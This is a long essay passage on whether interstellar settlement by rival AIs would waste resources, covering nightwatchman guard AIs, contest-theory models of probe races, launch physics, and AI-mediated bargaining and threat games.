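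Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single decision-maker, such as a world government, a dictator or an AI, that can solve the largest coordination problems. A singleton could prevent a race by deciding for everyone where probes go and what they do. Assadi warns that moving towards a world government would also increase the risk of global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because its rulers would have no better-governed neighbours to fall behind. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), Crawford proposes a federal structure as a safeguard, with governments for individual planets inside an interplanetary one. A federation still needs courts and police that can respond in time, so it suits the solar system much better than interstellar settlement.

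Governments might also forbid anyone to settle elsewhere, as the rulers do in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. A less wasteful policy would be to send machines to other stars to bring the resources home. The cargo would have to travel slowly, because moving hydrogen at half the speed of light takes about twenty times as much energy as fusing it would release. At 1% of the speed of light, moving it takes less than a hundredth of the fusion energy, but the journey from Andromeda lasts 250 million years. Machines able to dismantle distant stars would also have to stay obedient the whole time, so their owners would need almost as much confidence in them as in a nightwatchman.

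A fleet of nightwatchmen would be a singleton with very few duties. Nobody could overrule it, and it would settle the same few questions the same way everywhere. Unlike a world government, it would leave all other decisions to the settlers. It would also give a nervous government a reason to allow expansion, since no settlement could become a threat.

But it needs an author whom everyone trusts. Assadi discusses a similar idea, "treaty bots" that rivals build together to enforce their agreements, and illustrates the difficulty with a programming contest. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest asked for code that would check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The code had to look sound to expert judges while secretly letting one side cheat. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Assadi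 adds that the trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. Forethought relies on such proofs, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and rivals could hide a trap in the wording of the specification instead.

### How the guard itself could fail

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. Sandberg counts about 10²² stars in the reachable universe. If each star's nightwatchman faced only one critical decision, and decided by a vote among 31 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of a wrong decision anywhere would be about 3%. Voting can therefore keep random errors manageable, at least for a small number of decisions, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share.

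Forethought sees a trade-off in using different designs in different places. Suppose every design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If all settlements use the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are unprotected. If they use a hundred unrelated designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed. Using many designs would be better against suffering, which stays where it starts, because a flaw would expose only about a hundredth of the settlements, but much worse against vacuum decay, where one failure is enough. Putting three designs on every probe and requiring two to agree might help with both. The chance that two of the three were flawed would be about 3 in 10,000, provided that one bad design couldn't overpower the other two.

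No design would help if the code itself were bad. People who wrote a universal code in 1700 would probably have protected slave owners' property, and nightwatchmen would still be enforcing it. Forethought calls the proposal a lock-in event for this reason and wants any final code to come only after careful reflection. If the code were easy to change, anyone who gained control of the updates would control every settlement the updates could reach. A very short code would leave gaps, and a principal with a forbidden goal could use a superintelligent AI to look for them.

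Forethought's support is also conditional. It would probably oppose the whole scheme if engineers couldn't give strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. This condition is demanding but right, because an AI that can defeat everyone in a settlement can also rule it, and the settlers would have nobody to appeal to for millions of light years.

### What each principal could still do

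If the guarantees held, principals would keep far more freedom than any citizen has today. They could fill their regions with monasteries, markets, forests or nothing, and make their own laws about anything the code didn't cover. Forethought compares this with proposals to convert the universe into hedonium, which would allow no variety, and with proposals to let a wise AI make all the important decisions, which would leave people little choice.

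Privacy would depend on which harms the nightwatchman had to prevent. To stop a race, it would have to inspect launchers and measure how much energy went into them. To stop someone from destroying the universe, it might have to monitor every large industrial site. To prevent suffering, it would have to know what the computers were running, because a digital mind might be tormented on equipment that looked ordinary from outside. Forethought hopes to avoid anything like Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that would keep every person under constant observation, but its plan includes audits of computing.

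A principal worried only about the waste of shared resources could therefore support a much more limited guard that checked departing probes and ignored what people did at home. Its rules would be easier to write, since a limit on launch energy is simpler to define than which experiences count as torment. But the guard would still have to be strong enough to stop a launch by force.

The surveillance might not have to be permanent. Once every reachable system has an owner and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer reach the rest. Sandberg estimates that the galaxies will be that far apart in around 100 billion years. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point, and that most of the people who ever live might be born afterwards. Those people would live without surveillance, but also without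 protection from any owner who chose to torment them. Until the nightwatchmen switched off, people who wanted above all to live beyond the reach of any authority could not do so.

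## Whether spending more wins a larger share

Guards on every probe and titles agreed in advance would both take years to negotiate. How much they would save depends on how much an unregulated race would waste, which depends on whether using more resources wins a settler a larger share. If burning twice as much wins twice as many stars, everyone has a reason to burn more, and most of the effort cancels out. If probes that use few resources do nearly as well as those that use many, the race would leave most resources intact without any agreement.

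### Dai's two galaxies

Wei Dai proposed a small model of such a race in 2026, during an online debate with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors of *AI 2040*. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they own. It is a contest model, a game in which each player's share of a prize depends on its spending relative to the others. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, gives the example of two political parties, each with a chance of winning office equal to its share of the total advertising. Dai's players divide the second galaxy by the same formula. If player A burns c_A and player B burns c_B, A ends up with

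0.5 − c_A + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

Burning a little more raises A's share of the second galaxy at a rate of c_B/(c_A + c_B)², so A keeps burning until this rate falls to one. The players are alike, so both burn the same amount c. The rate is then 1/(4c), which equals one when c is 0.25. Each player burns half of what they own, and together they destroy half of the first galaxy. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If neither had burned anything and they had split the second galaxy evenly, each would have had a whole galaxy.

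Restraint doesn't last unless something enforces it. Suppose both players promise to burn only 0.05, which would leave each with 0.95. If B keeps the promise, A can burn about 0.17 and finish with 1.10, while B drops to 0.67.

Dai considered only two players, but the standard mathematics of contests extends the example to more. If n equal players each own 1/n of the first galaxy, each burns (n − 1)/n² of that galaxy, for a total of (n − 1)/n. Ten players burn 90% of it and finish with 0.11 of a galaxy each instead of 0.2, and billions of players burn nearly all of it.

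### How decisive the spending is

Dai's formula assumes that a player who spends twice as much as a rival gets twice the share. A more general version makes each share proportional to spending raised to a power r, and economists call r decisiveness. Dai's formula is the case where r = 1. If r is 0.1 instead, a player who spends twice as much as a rival gets a share only 7% larger.

Together, the n players now spend r(n − 1)/n of the first galaxy's value. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) puts the limit of this formula at r = n/(n − 1). From that point on, the contest uses up the whole value of the prize on average, so the players gain nothing from competing. The limit is r = 2 for two players and just above r = 1 for billions.

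| Decisiveness (r) | Two players burn | Ten players burn | Billions burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going from two players to billions at most doubles the loss, while changing r can change it a hundredfold. If billions of AIs formed two rival alliances, they would still waste at least half as much as before, so alliances help only a little unless they also reach a deal with each other.

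Inequality can reduce the waste. Suppose one of Dai's two players owns 1% of the first galaxy and the other owns 99%. The poorer player burns its entire 1%, and the richer one does best by burning 9% of the galaxy. Together they lose a tenth of the galaxy, instead of the half they would lose if they owned equal shares. The poorer player turns 1% of the first galaxy into 10% of the second.

A high r could end the contest as well as make it wasteful. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) studies people who seize and defend resources with no authority above them. This arrangement lasts only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy, which in space would probably mean rule by whoever was ahead.

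The table is probably only a rough guide, because it describes players who all choose at once, whereas launches might follow one another over decades. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), when players move in sequence, even a small number of them together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. A few governments watching each other's launch sites could then waste nearly as much as billions of individuals.

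A galaxy might also change hands gradually, through many separate races for its stars. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that two sides competing for one prize through a series of battles never use up its full value, as long as the series can end after a finite number of battles. If equal effort gives each side an even chance in every battle, they can use up at most 75% of the prize's value in a best-of-three series and 87.5% in a best-of-five. This limit approaches 100% as the shortest possible series gets longer, so a contest over thousands of stars could still use up nearly all of the galaxy's value.

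The size of the prize can also affect what fraction of it contestants burn. Dai's players would burn the same fraction of any prize they had the resources to compete for. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives an example in which costs rise with the square of effort and the fraction burned grows in proportion to the prize. For a large enough prize the fraction exceeds 100%, although contestants who were free to stay out would presumably do so before it got that high.

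### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt's objection is, in effect, that r is close to zero. Greenblatt thought settlers could send enormous numbers of probes at nearly the highest possible speed using a very small fraction of their resources. Burning more would then gain them nothing, so they would waste little even if they never negotiated. Greenblatt was not very confident in this view and had not studied the question closely.

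*The strategy-stealing assumption* discusses the idea that any group can keep its share of influence by copying the tactics of others. Dai doubted this, partly because a race that destroys resources shrinks the total to be shared.

Dai first answered with a language model's argument that the energy a probe needs grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light, so racers would have to turn almost all the matter around them into propulsion. Another participant replied that this was not quantitative enough. Past some point, they said, adding another nine to 99.9…% of the speed of light can't give a meaningful advantage, especially if converting matter into the extra speed takes time. Dai agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

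### The price of another nine

Sandberg worked out the basic trade-off in 2018. Suppose a group devotes a certain mass to its expansion, builds a fraction f of it into probes, and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes then reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is now the speed of light. For 99% of the speed of light, the group can build 14% of the mass into probes and has to burn 86%. For 99.9%, it can build only 4.5% into probes, so the same mass supplies about a third as many.

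Over a billion light years, ignoring cosmic expansion, the faster probe arrives 9.1 million years earlier. Launching it takes 3.5 times as much energy if both probes have the same mass, but the faster probe must carry more fuel to stop. The table uses the 30-gram machine and the antimatter engine that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. Its launch energies exclude the energy needed to make the antimatter.

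| Speed (share of light speed) | Years behind light after a billion light years | Launch mass | Launch energy, compared with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.1 million | 3.2 kg | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 24 kg | 27 |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 190 kg | 670 |

Each extra nine in the speed takes about 25 times as much energy as the one before and saves a tenth as much time. This supports Greenblatt's side, because the absolute amounts are small. A swarm around the Sun could supply the energy for Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter fleet in 2.3 hours at 99% of the speed of light, two or three days at 99.9%, and about two months at 99.99%.

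The energy needed for speed depends heavily on the engine. With fusion, stopping a 30-gram machine from 99.9% of the speed of light takes a probe of about a million billion tonnes, and launching that one probe to one galaxy would use the Sun's entire output for nearly 180 years. Settlers who had nothing better than fusion could use a great deal of energy on speed, though they might also find ways to brake without fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the gas and magnetic fields of the galaxy they are approaching.

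Even a nine-million-year delay may matter very little to an owner, because a galaxy that will last for trillions of years loses less than a hundred-thousandth of its useful life in that time. Extra speed matters mainly when a rival is heading for the same galaxy, since even a small lead may then decide who gets it. Sandberg considers two groups that start at the same time and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send the same kind of probe to each of the poorer group's targets, add slightly more energy, and win every race. In contest terms, r is then far above one.

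The poorer group could concentrate its resources on a few desirable galaxies and send fewer, faster probes. If the richer group noticed, it could do the same, so secrecy and random choice of targets would become valuable. Each side would have a reason to keep adding energy until its probes reached a speed that nobody could exceed.

### Dust, gas and heat

Collisions may destroy a probe long before it reaches a speed at which going any faster is worthless. Sandberg assumes that a probe survives an impact only if the impact's energy is less than the energy that holds the probe's material together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. By this standard, a one-kilogram probe could safely hit a dust grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, which Sandberg uses as a plausible hazard, at no more than 63% of the speed of light, but a 100-kilogram probe could do so at 99.9%. Heavier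 probes can therefore travel faster safely, and in principle racers could keep building faster and more heavily shielded ones.

The physics of these impacts is still uncertain. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) estimates that a dust grain wider than 0.015 millimetres would destroy a gram-sized craft flying to the nearest star system. Smaller grains leave craters, and heavy atoms in the gas damage a quartz surface to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres. At much higher speeds, each atom in a grain carries far more energy than is needed to break the bonds in solid matter. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) suggests treating the grain as a droplet of plasma and notes that no theory describes what happens when it hits a solid. The only protection may be a thick solid shield at the front that the dust gradually wears away.

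Even a probe shielded against dust has to withstand heat, because the thin gas between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of high-energy particles. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre wide would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A metre-long needle with a front of one square centimetre could reach about 99.995% without getting hotter than that. At that speed, it would arrive 54,000 years after light on a journey of a billion light years, so racers could still gain time if they found a better design.

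These temperatures apply to flights within a galaxy. Space between galaxies is much emptier, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest building launch sites several thousand light years outside the Milky Way to avoid most of the dust. The highest practical speed is therefore unknown, and it may differ between flights within a galaxy and flights to other galaxies.

If such a ceiling exists, reaching it should use only a small part of what settlers can claim. Settlers who need more energy than one star supplies must harvest others. The energy available grows with the volume they harvest, so for probes of a fixed mass, the radius of that volume grows only as the cube root of γ, the factor by which motion multiplies a probe's total energy. Sandberg compares γ = 2, or 87% of the speed of light, with γ = 100 million, where even the faint radiation that fills space would begin to create particles in front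 of the probe. The higher speed requires a radius only 464 times as large.

This calculation leaves out the extra fuel that a faster probe needs to stop. With a perfect rocket, the launch mass also grows roughly in proportion to γ, so the radius grows as γ to the power of two-thirds. That hardly matters at speeds a probe could survive. Raising such a rocket's γ from 2 to 100 takes about 5,000 times as much energy, but at γ = 2 the swarm could power the whole fleet in less than a minute.

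### Gathering energy nearby

A group that spends less at the start can still win if it gathers more resources before launching. In an example from Sandberg, one group controls 80% of the solar system's resources and sends probes to a destination 200 light years away at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. A second group can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so its trip would take about 360 years. If it first expands to nearby stars and collects their energy, it can arrive after 214 years. To overtake the first group, it has to gather energy for at least seven years, but no more than forty, or the first group's lead will be too great.

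This strategy works even better over longer distances, because the time spent gathering becomes a smaller part of the journey. The first group could have used it too, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake. If everyone gathers first, the race begins with a contest for the nearest stars, which settlers use as fuel.

It can also be worth waiting to launch a faster probe. Over a billion light years, increasing a probe's speed by one-billionth of the speed of light makes up for launching a year later. A probe that travels at 99.9% of the speed of light could leave nine million years after one that travels at 99% and still arrive first over that distance. Sandberg infers that rational groups might wait until their technology has stopped improving. Since the richer group would then win, the poorer one might be tempted to launch early in secret.

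A faster launch lets a coasting probe reach galaxies farther away, because cosmic expansion gradually slows the probe relative to the galaxies around it. With the cosmological figures that Armstrong and Sandberg use, a probe launched at 99.9% of the speed of light could eventually reach about a third more galaxies than one launched at 99%. But settlers could reach those extra galaxies without the faster launch if the probe stopped now and then to regain its speed. Sandberg reports that at half the speed of light, one stop every billion years extends the range by 86%. Each stop only has to supply enough energy to send one probe, plus a few spares, on the next leg.

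### More probes at the same speed

Dai suggested in the debate that even if extra speed had no value, settlers could gain an advantage by sending more colony ships, or warships to escort them. Sandberg had reached a similar conclusion. Once both sides' probes travel at the highest possible speed, each launch is a bet that the probe will arrive first or that the rival's will fail on the way. Settlers might treat probes as "lottery tickets" and send some that would probably never arrive.

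Dai's formula describes such a lottery well. Suppose several settlers send identical probes to the same star, and chance delays affect each probe independently. Each probe is then equally likely to arrive first, whether the delays last minutes or centuries. A settler who sent 30 of the 100 probes has a 30% chance of winning, so the chance of winning is proportional to spending (r = 1). If billions of settlers could keep sending more probes, their combined spending would nearly equal the full value of the star.

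In practice, r may be lower. Probes that follow the same route through the same dust may fail together, and a design flaw would affect every copy. In those cases the hundredth probe adds much less than the first. Sending a second probe to the same star is also a poor use of energy while unclaimed stars remain within easy reach, because that probe could have gone to one of them.

Probes launched later are also less likely to arrive first. If chance delays spread the arrivals over a thousand years, a probe launched 10,000 years after the others has almost no chance. Settlers can therefore use up only the energy they manage to put into launches within the first thousand years or so. If they rely on sunlight, that is at most about one ten-millionth of what a star like the Sun emits over its life of about 10 billion years.

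### Short hops and fast harvesting

Dai asked whether the sceptics were assuming that probes could fly straight across the universe, or that harvesting a star would take millions or billions of years. If both assumptions were false, settlers in each galaxy would keep finding new targets and have the energy to race for them.

Suppose first that probes can fly directly to every reachable galaxy. People might burn the whole solar system competing for them, but even with billions of competitors and a very high r, that loss would be negligible compared with billions of galaxies. A settler who used one star in each galaxy to reach the others would also burn only a tiny part of that galaxy.

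Now suppose that probes can't fly farther than ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, as in Dai's example. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, neighbouring bright galaxies are about 13 million light years apart on average, so the longest hop is about 130 million light years. Settlers would need around a hundred hops to reach the limit of the antimatter fleet's range. Each shell of newly settled galaxies contains only slightly more galaxies than the last, so settlers have roughly one galaxy to use up for each new one they can win. Dai's model, in which settlers stake one galaxy to win another, then fits quite well. Only about 3% of the galaxies lie in the outermost shell, where nothing is left to race for, and settlers might burn much of the other 97%. This would be close to Hanson's outcome and would not require anyone's values to change along the way.

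They could do so only if they could harvest galaxies quickly. Over a hop of 130 million light years, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light arrives about 1.3 million years after light would. A faster probe could save at most that much time, so nobody can gain by taking longer than that to collect energy for one. In 1.3 million years, a star like the Sun emits about 0.013% of its lifetime output. Settlers who lived on starlight would leave almost everything intact, even if they raced as hard as possible on every hop. They could burn planets too, but planets usually contain little of a system's mass.

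Dai proposed going faster by converting matter directly into energy, for example by feeding it to small black holes, which would emit the energy as Hawking radiation. This would also release far more energy than starlight, since stars convert less than a thousandth of their mass into light over their lives. However, consuming the Sun this way in a million years would require handling about 15 million times its present power output. The machines would have to shed an enormous amount of heat, and even a small leak could destroy them. Known physics doesn't obviously forbid this, but even if the process works, it may not be possible to run it at that scale.

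A third participant in the debate at first thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would squander most resources, but lowered the probability to about 30% after studying the question. The main reasons were the steeply diminishing returns to speed, the shielding that faster probes need, and the difficulty of quickly using energy that a star would otherwise release over billions of years. The participant also thought settlers could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, but was less sure about travel between galaxies. Sending ever more spacecraft to contest each system might still cause similar waste, and the participant thought nobody yet had strong arguments either way.

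Dai thought two other arguments might be stronger than the one about speed. The first is that war could destroy resources, and even the possibility of war would favor those willing to risk it. The second is that the value of matter may grow faster than its quantity. A black hole's capacity to absorb disorder increases with the square of its mass, so someone with twice as much matter might get more than twice as much use from it. If so, a large share is worth more than under Dai's simple payoff, and competitors have a stronger reason to fight for it.

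### Sandberg's conclusion and the missing estimate

Sandberg concluded that the analysis does not support the view that large-scale settlement would waste significant resources. The mass of one solar system, turned into probes and launch energy, could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. A group could use up any amount of matter by launching enormous numbers of probes, but this would be rational only if most were likely to fail on the way or if the group was gambling against a rival at the speed limit.

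The second exception could cover much of what billions of competing AIs would do, so the conclusion is less reassuring for them than for a single civilisation. Sandberg also warned that nobody can enforce coordination once settlers are far apart, so there could still be major waste if they left with bad rules or none. Part of this warning relied on the claim that using energy early yields 10³⁰ times less computation than waiting to use it, which Bennett and his co-authors later disputed. The rest doesn't depend on that claim, because conflicts can destroy resources whenever they happen.

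To settle the disagreement, somebody would have to estimate how fast settlers can turn a star into launches. Forethought identifies the same gap, asking how feasible it would be to harvest most of a star's energy quickly, either to speed up probes or to launch more of them. Let h be the share of a star's usable energy that settlers can put into launches each year, and let w be the number of years during which a later launch still has a reasonable chance of winning. The share they can burn in the race is then at most about

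h × w,

or all of it if the product exceeds one. With starlight alone, h is about one ten-billionth. For Dai's hops between galaxies, w is at most about 1.3 million years, which gives the 0.013% above. If machines could consume a star in 10,000 years, h would be one ten-thousandth, and settlers would have time to burn the whole star more than a hundred times over.

The product is only an upper limit, and how much of it people would burn depends on r. A simulation could estimate r by giving rival fleets realistic engines, dust losses and random delays, then measuring how often an extra probe changes the winner. It would also need the longest distance a probe can safely fly, since that determines how many galaxies settlers can win for each one they burn. But if h is close to the starlight figure, none of this would change the answer much, because settlers could not burn a large share of the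 stars.

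## Whether AIs serving different people would reach and keep a deal

If settlers can burn a large share of the stars by racing, they all gain from agreeing not to race. In Dai's contest, racing leaves each player with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of a whole one, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 0.75. Greenblatt thinks AIs would find such a deal fairly easily. Dai replies that even an easy negotiation can favour whoever is most willing to risk destroying everything.

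### Coase's argument and the cost of haggling

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people who harm one another would settle the matter privately. Suppose the driver of a diesel truck saves $3 by cutting through a street where fifty households would each pay 20 cents to avoid the fumes. If the households have a right to clean air, the driver would owe them $10 for the shortcut, so he takes the longer route. If the driver has a right to use the street, the households can pay him $4 to stay away. He avoids the street either way, and the right only determines who bears the cost. In practice, fifty neighbours don't organise to make such a payment when each has only 20 cents at stake.

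Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks AI could make such deals routine. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines everyone having an AI delegate that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day. A truck's delegate would see a price for entering a street and compare it with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed a clear road to the hospital, the other delegates could drop their price to zero. If a factory wanted to pollute more, 10,000 residents could instantly form a bargaining group.

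*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter about AI agents that act for people, similarly predicts that these agents will dramatically lower the cost of doing business in digital markets. Obadia's (2026) programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA describes agents that could also check whether the other side has done what it promised. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on delegating decisions to AI, reports that people act more fairly in bargaining games when they use a programmed agent.

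AIs might also make more believable promises than people can. Nobody can look inside a person's head to see whether they mean to keep their word, but an AI's owner could let a rival inspect its program. The owner and the rival could also hand the decision to an AI they had built together, like the treaty bots that Assadi discusses.

Greenblatt is optimistic mainly because he expects few principals to have values like those of Shulman's Locusts. A deal has to offer each side something. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy people, or just to own a pleasant galaxy, loses when a race burns matter and will give up something to stop it. A locust has little use for stars left intact behind the frontier, so the others have little to offer it.

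### Holdouts

Eight billion people form 32 billion billion pairs, so even AIs would probably bargain in groups instead of pair by pair. If a group needs everyone's consent, each member can threaten to block the deal. In Krier's example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to buy the agreement of every homeowner nearby, and one of them might demand an absurd price.

Krier suggests that the homeowners form a club. Each privately tells the software the lowest payment they would accept, the software makes the developer a single offer, and everyone gets the same amount. Krier argues that each homeowner then does best by answering honestly, because asking for too much might prevent the deal and wouldn't raise their own payment.

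That isn't true if everyone has to agree. Suppose each of a hundred homeowners would accept $1,000, and one of them guesses that the developer can afford $3,000 each. If that homeowner claims a minimum of $2,900, the common price rises to $2,900, and the homeowner gains $1,900 by lying. Honesty is safe only if nobody has a veto, so that the group can go ahead without the person who asks for the most. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they name, so someone who claimed $10 million for an unspoiled view would pay tax on $10 million. Both remedies require an authority that the holdout has to obey.

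A treaty against racing would have no such authority at first, and a holdout could refuse to sign. Suppose most people form a bloc that burns only as much as it needs to against the outsiders. In Dai's contest, if the outsiders are many small owners who together hold 1% of the first galaxy, they finish with ten times what they started with, as the poorer player did in the unequal version. The bloc's members finish with 1.8 times their starting amount, rather than the 2 times they would get if everyone joined. The outsiders' advantage shrinks as more people leave, but it never disappears, so each remaining member has a reason to leave too.

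The bloc therefore has to make staying out unattractive. It could refuse to trade with outsiders or keep them away from the launchers, but only while everyone still lives in one solar system. The bloc also has to decide what to give people born and AIs built after the signing, who never agreed to the treaty. They have every reason to break it if they get nothing, but if each of them gets a full share, existing members can enlarge their own side by creating more of them.

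### Hidden strength, bluffing and fairness

Two sides can also miss a good deal because each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two groups could fight over a galaxy worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both know the stronger group would win 70% of the time, fighting is worth 60 to the stronger and 20 to the weaker. Any split that gives the stronger group between 60 and 80 is better for both. But if each believes it would win 70% of the time, each demands at least 60, and no split of the 100 can satisfy both.

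AIs could compare their evidence until they agreed about who would win, but some evidence loses its value once a rival has seen it. In Sandberg's analysis of races between probes, the richer group can win every race if it knows the poorer group's plans. If the poorer group proved how fast its probes were, the richer group would know what speed to beat.

Each side may also not know what the other wants. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit them both, no voluntary and unsubsidised trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile sale. In a standard example, each side's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Even under the best rule, a sale happens only if the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does, and about 16% of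 the possible gain is lost.

An AI that could prove what its principal wanted would avoid this loss. Some principals would prefer not to let others inspect their AIs so that they could bluff, but refusing would look suspicious if most others allowed inspection. A more determined bluffer could give the AI false preferences before the inspection.

People who hide nothing may still disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky has suggested how an AI could refuse unfair offers without always losing the deal. Suppose it thinks an even split of $10 is fair and the other side wants to keep $6. The AI accepts slightly less than five times in six, so the other side gets slightly less than $5 on average and gains nothing by asking for more than half. If the other side sincerely believes $6 is its fair share, the two lose the whole $10 about one time in six. A critic replied that in more complicated bargains,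 where ideas of fairness may be much further apart, this policy could waste almost as much as never giving in. An AI could revise its idea of fairness after many rejections, but a rival might then exploit it by rejecting everything.

### Keeping promises

Even a deal that everyone likes may not last if the balance of power changes. Krier discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records of deals would make abuses harder to hide, but still wants a state with courts to enforce contracts. Settlers in other galaxies would have no such state unless something like a nightwatchman travelled with them.

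*Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) lists obstacles to such deals that would arise even on Earth. AIs could write a 20,000-page contract covering more possibilities than a person could understand, but a person might have to sign it and be liable for it. The other side would need proof that an agent represented the person it claimed to. No contract covers everything, so the parties would also have to trust each other about the rest, and Bryan asks what would make AIs settle into cooperation instead of mutual suspicion.

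*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that delegating to AI agents may speed up conflict as well as agreement. Agents that constantly look for better offers and switch to them could destabilise markets that would otherwise have settled into cooperation. A treaty among AIs could become unstable in the same way if each AI kept checking whether the person it serves would now do better by leaving.

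### Copying a rival's strategy

Ordinary people might not need a deal to keep their share of influence when competing with ruthless ones. In a 2019 essay, Christiano set out the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and equally capable AIs could do too. He uses "influence" to mean something its owner can later use for many purposes, such as wealth or control of territory. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 99% of the influence. Among billions of aligned AIs, someone who starts with a billionth of the resources can likewise expect to keep about a billionth of the influence.

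If a hundred equally rich groups all use the best strategy available, none has an advantage, so each can expect 1% of whatever is left at the end. That is as much as each group started with if the total is fixed, but less if the strategy destroys resources. In Dai's contest, the players copy each other perfectly and split everything evenly, but they lose a quarter of what they could have had.

Greenblatt thinks the total would be nearly fixed if people had almost completely solved alignment. He thinks people who care about the long-term future mainly want resources, and what one side gains the other loses, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Dai disagrees, partly because of the race itself and partly because of war. Dai argues that even without a war, one side can threaten mutual destruction, and a side that cares about what would be destroyed can't convincingly make the same threat.

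### The button game

Dai invented a small game to show how this works. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that only one of them can win, and both may lose it. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and ruin for both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0, so it doesn't care whether A wins or both are ruined.

A moves first and has a button. If A presses it, A wins with 60% probability, and otherwise both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the prize, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

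On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. A can work this out in advance. If A passes, B presses, and A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. If A presses, it gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. If A surrenders, it gets 2, so it surrenders.

Nobody presses the button, so nothing is destroyed. But B gets its best result and A gets its second best, even though both had the same button with the same odds. B has the advantage because it would rather gamble on ruin than accept an even chance that A wins. A can't make the same threat, since B knows that A would rather surrender than press. A policy of ignoring threats wouldn't help A either, because B isn't bluffing.

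If B had a little goodwill and valued A's victory at more than 0.6, a fifth of the value of its own, it would pass rather than press. A would then pass too and get 2.5 on average from the even chance. If instead A were less tolerant and valued B's victory at less than 1.8, A would press, and there would be a 40% chance that both lost everything. A's tolerance avoids that risk for both players, but B gets all the benefit.

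Binding promises help whoever makes them first. Suppose A's AI could publicly bind itself to press unless B bound itself to pass. B would agree, because an even chance is worth 1.5 to B and B gets nothing if A presses. A would then get 2.5 instead of 2. But if B had already bound itself to press whatever A did, A would again do best to surrender. If both made these commitments at the same time, A would have to press. Being able to make verifiable commitments therefore doesn't guarantee a peaceful deal, and it might start a race to commit first.

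In a negotiation over galaxies, A might want happy people to live everywhere and not much care who creates them, while B might rather see the stars burned than let unbelievers have them. If B's AI is faithful, it will carry out B's threat to burn the stars, and A will have to offer B a larger share. Other principals would notice that this worked and might try to seem just as uncompromising. How much this matters depends on how many people would still prefer ruin to an equal share after long reflection. Greenblatt expects few people to hold extreme, locust-like values, but someone can value the stars for ordinary reasons and still prefer ruin to a rival's victory.

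### When twice as much matter is worth four times as much

Dai's point about black holes is another reason the total might not be fixed. A black hole's capacity to absorb disorder grows with the square of its mass. If the value of matter grew with its quantity in the same way, someone who owned 1% of it would have only a ten-thousandth of the value that a single owner of all of it would have. A small owner who copied a large owner's strategy perfectly would still fall far behind.

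Equal shares would also be less attractive. Two people with half the matter each would each have a quarter of the full value, so both would prefer a coin toss for all the matter, which is worth half the full value on average. They would even prefer an evenly matched war to a secure half, as long as the war destroyed less than 29% of the matter. They could match the coin toss's average value by putting all their matter into one black hole and sharing its capacity equally, but they would then have to trust whoever controlled it. Growing returns therefore make cooperation more valuable and betrayal more tempting.

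Defenders of the strategy-stealing assumption reply that people who invoke it rarely claim it holds exactly. They say it serves as a baseline for asking why it fails in a particular case and how much difference that makes. One defender counted the ways it can fail that Christiano listed in his essay and found that only two depend on the total not being fixed. Christiano later said he would welcome a better name for the research goal of making such an assumption true.

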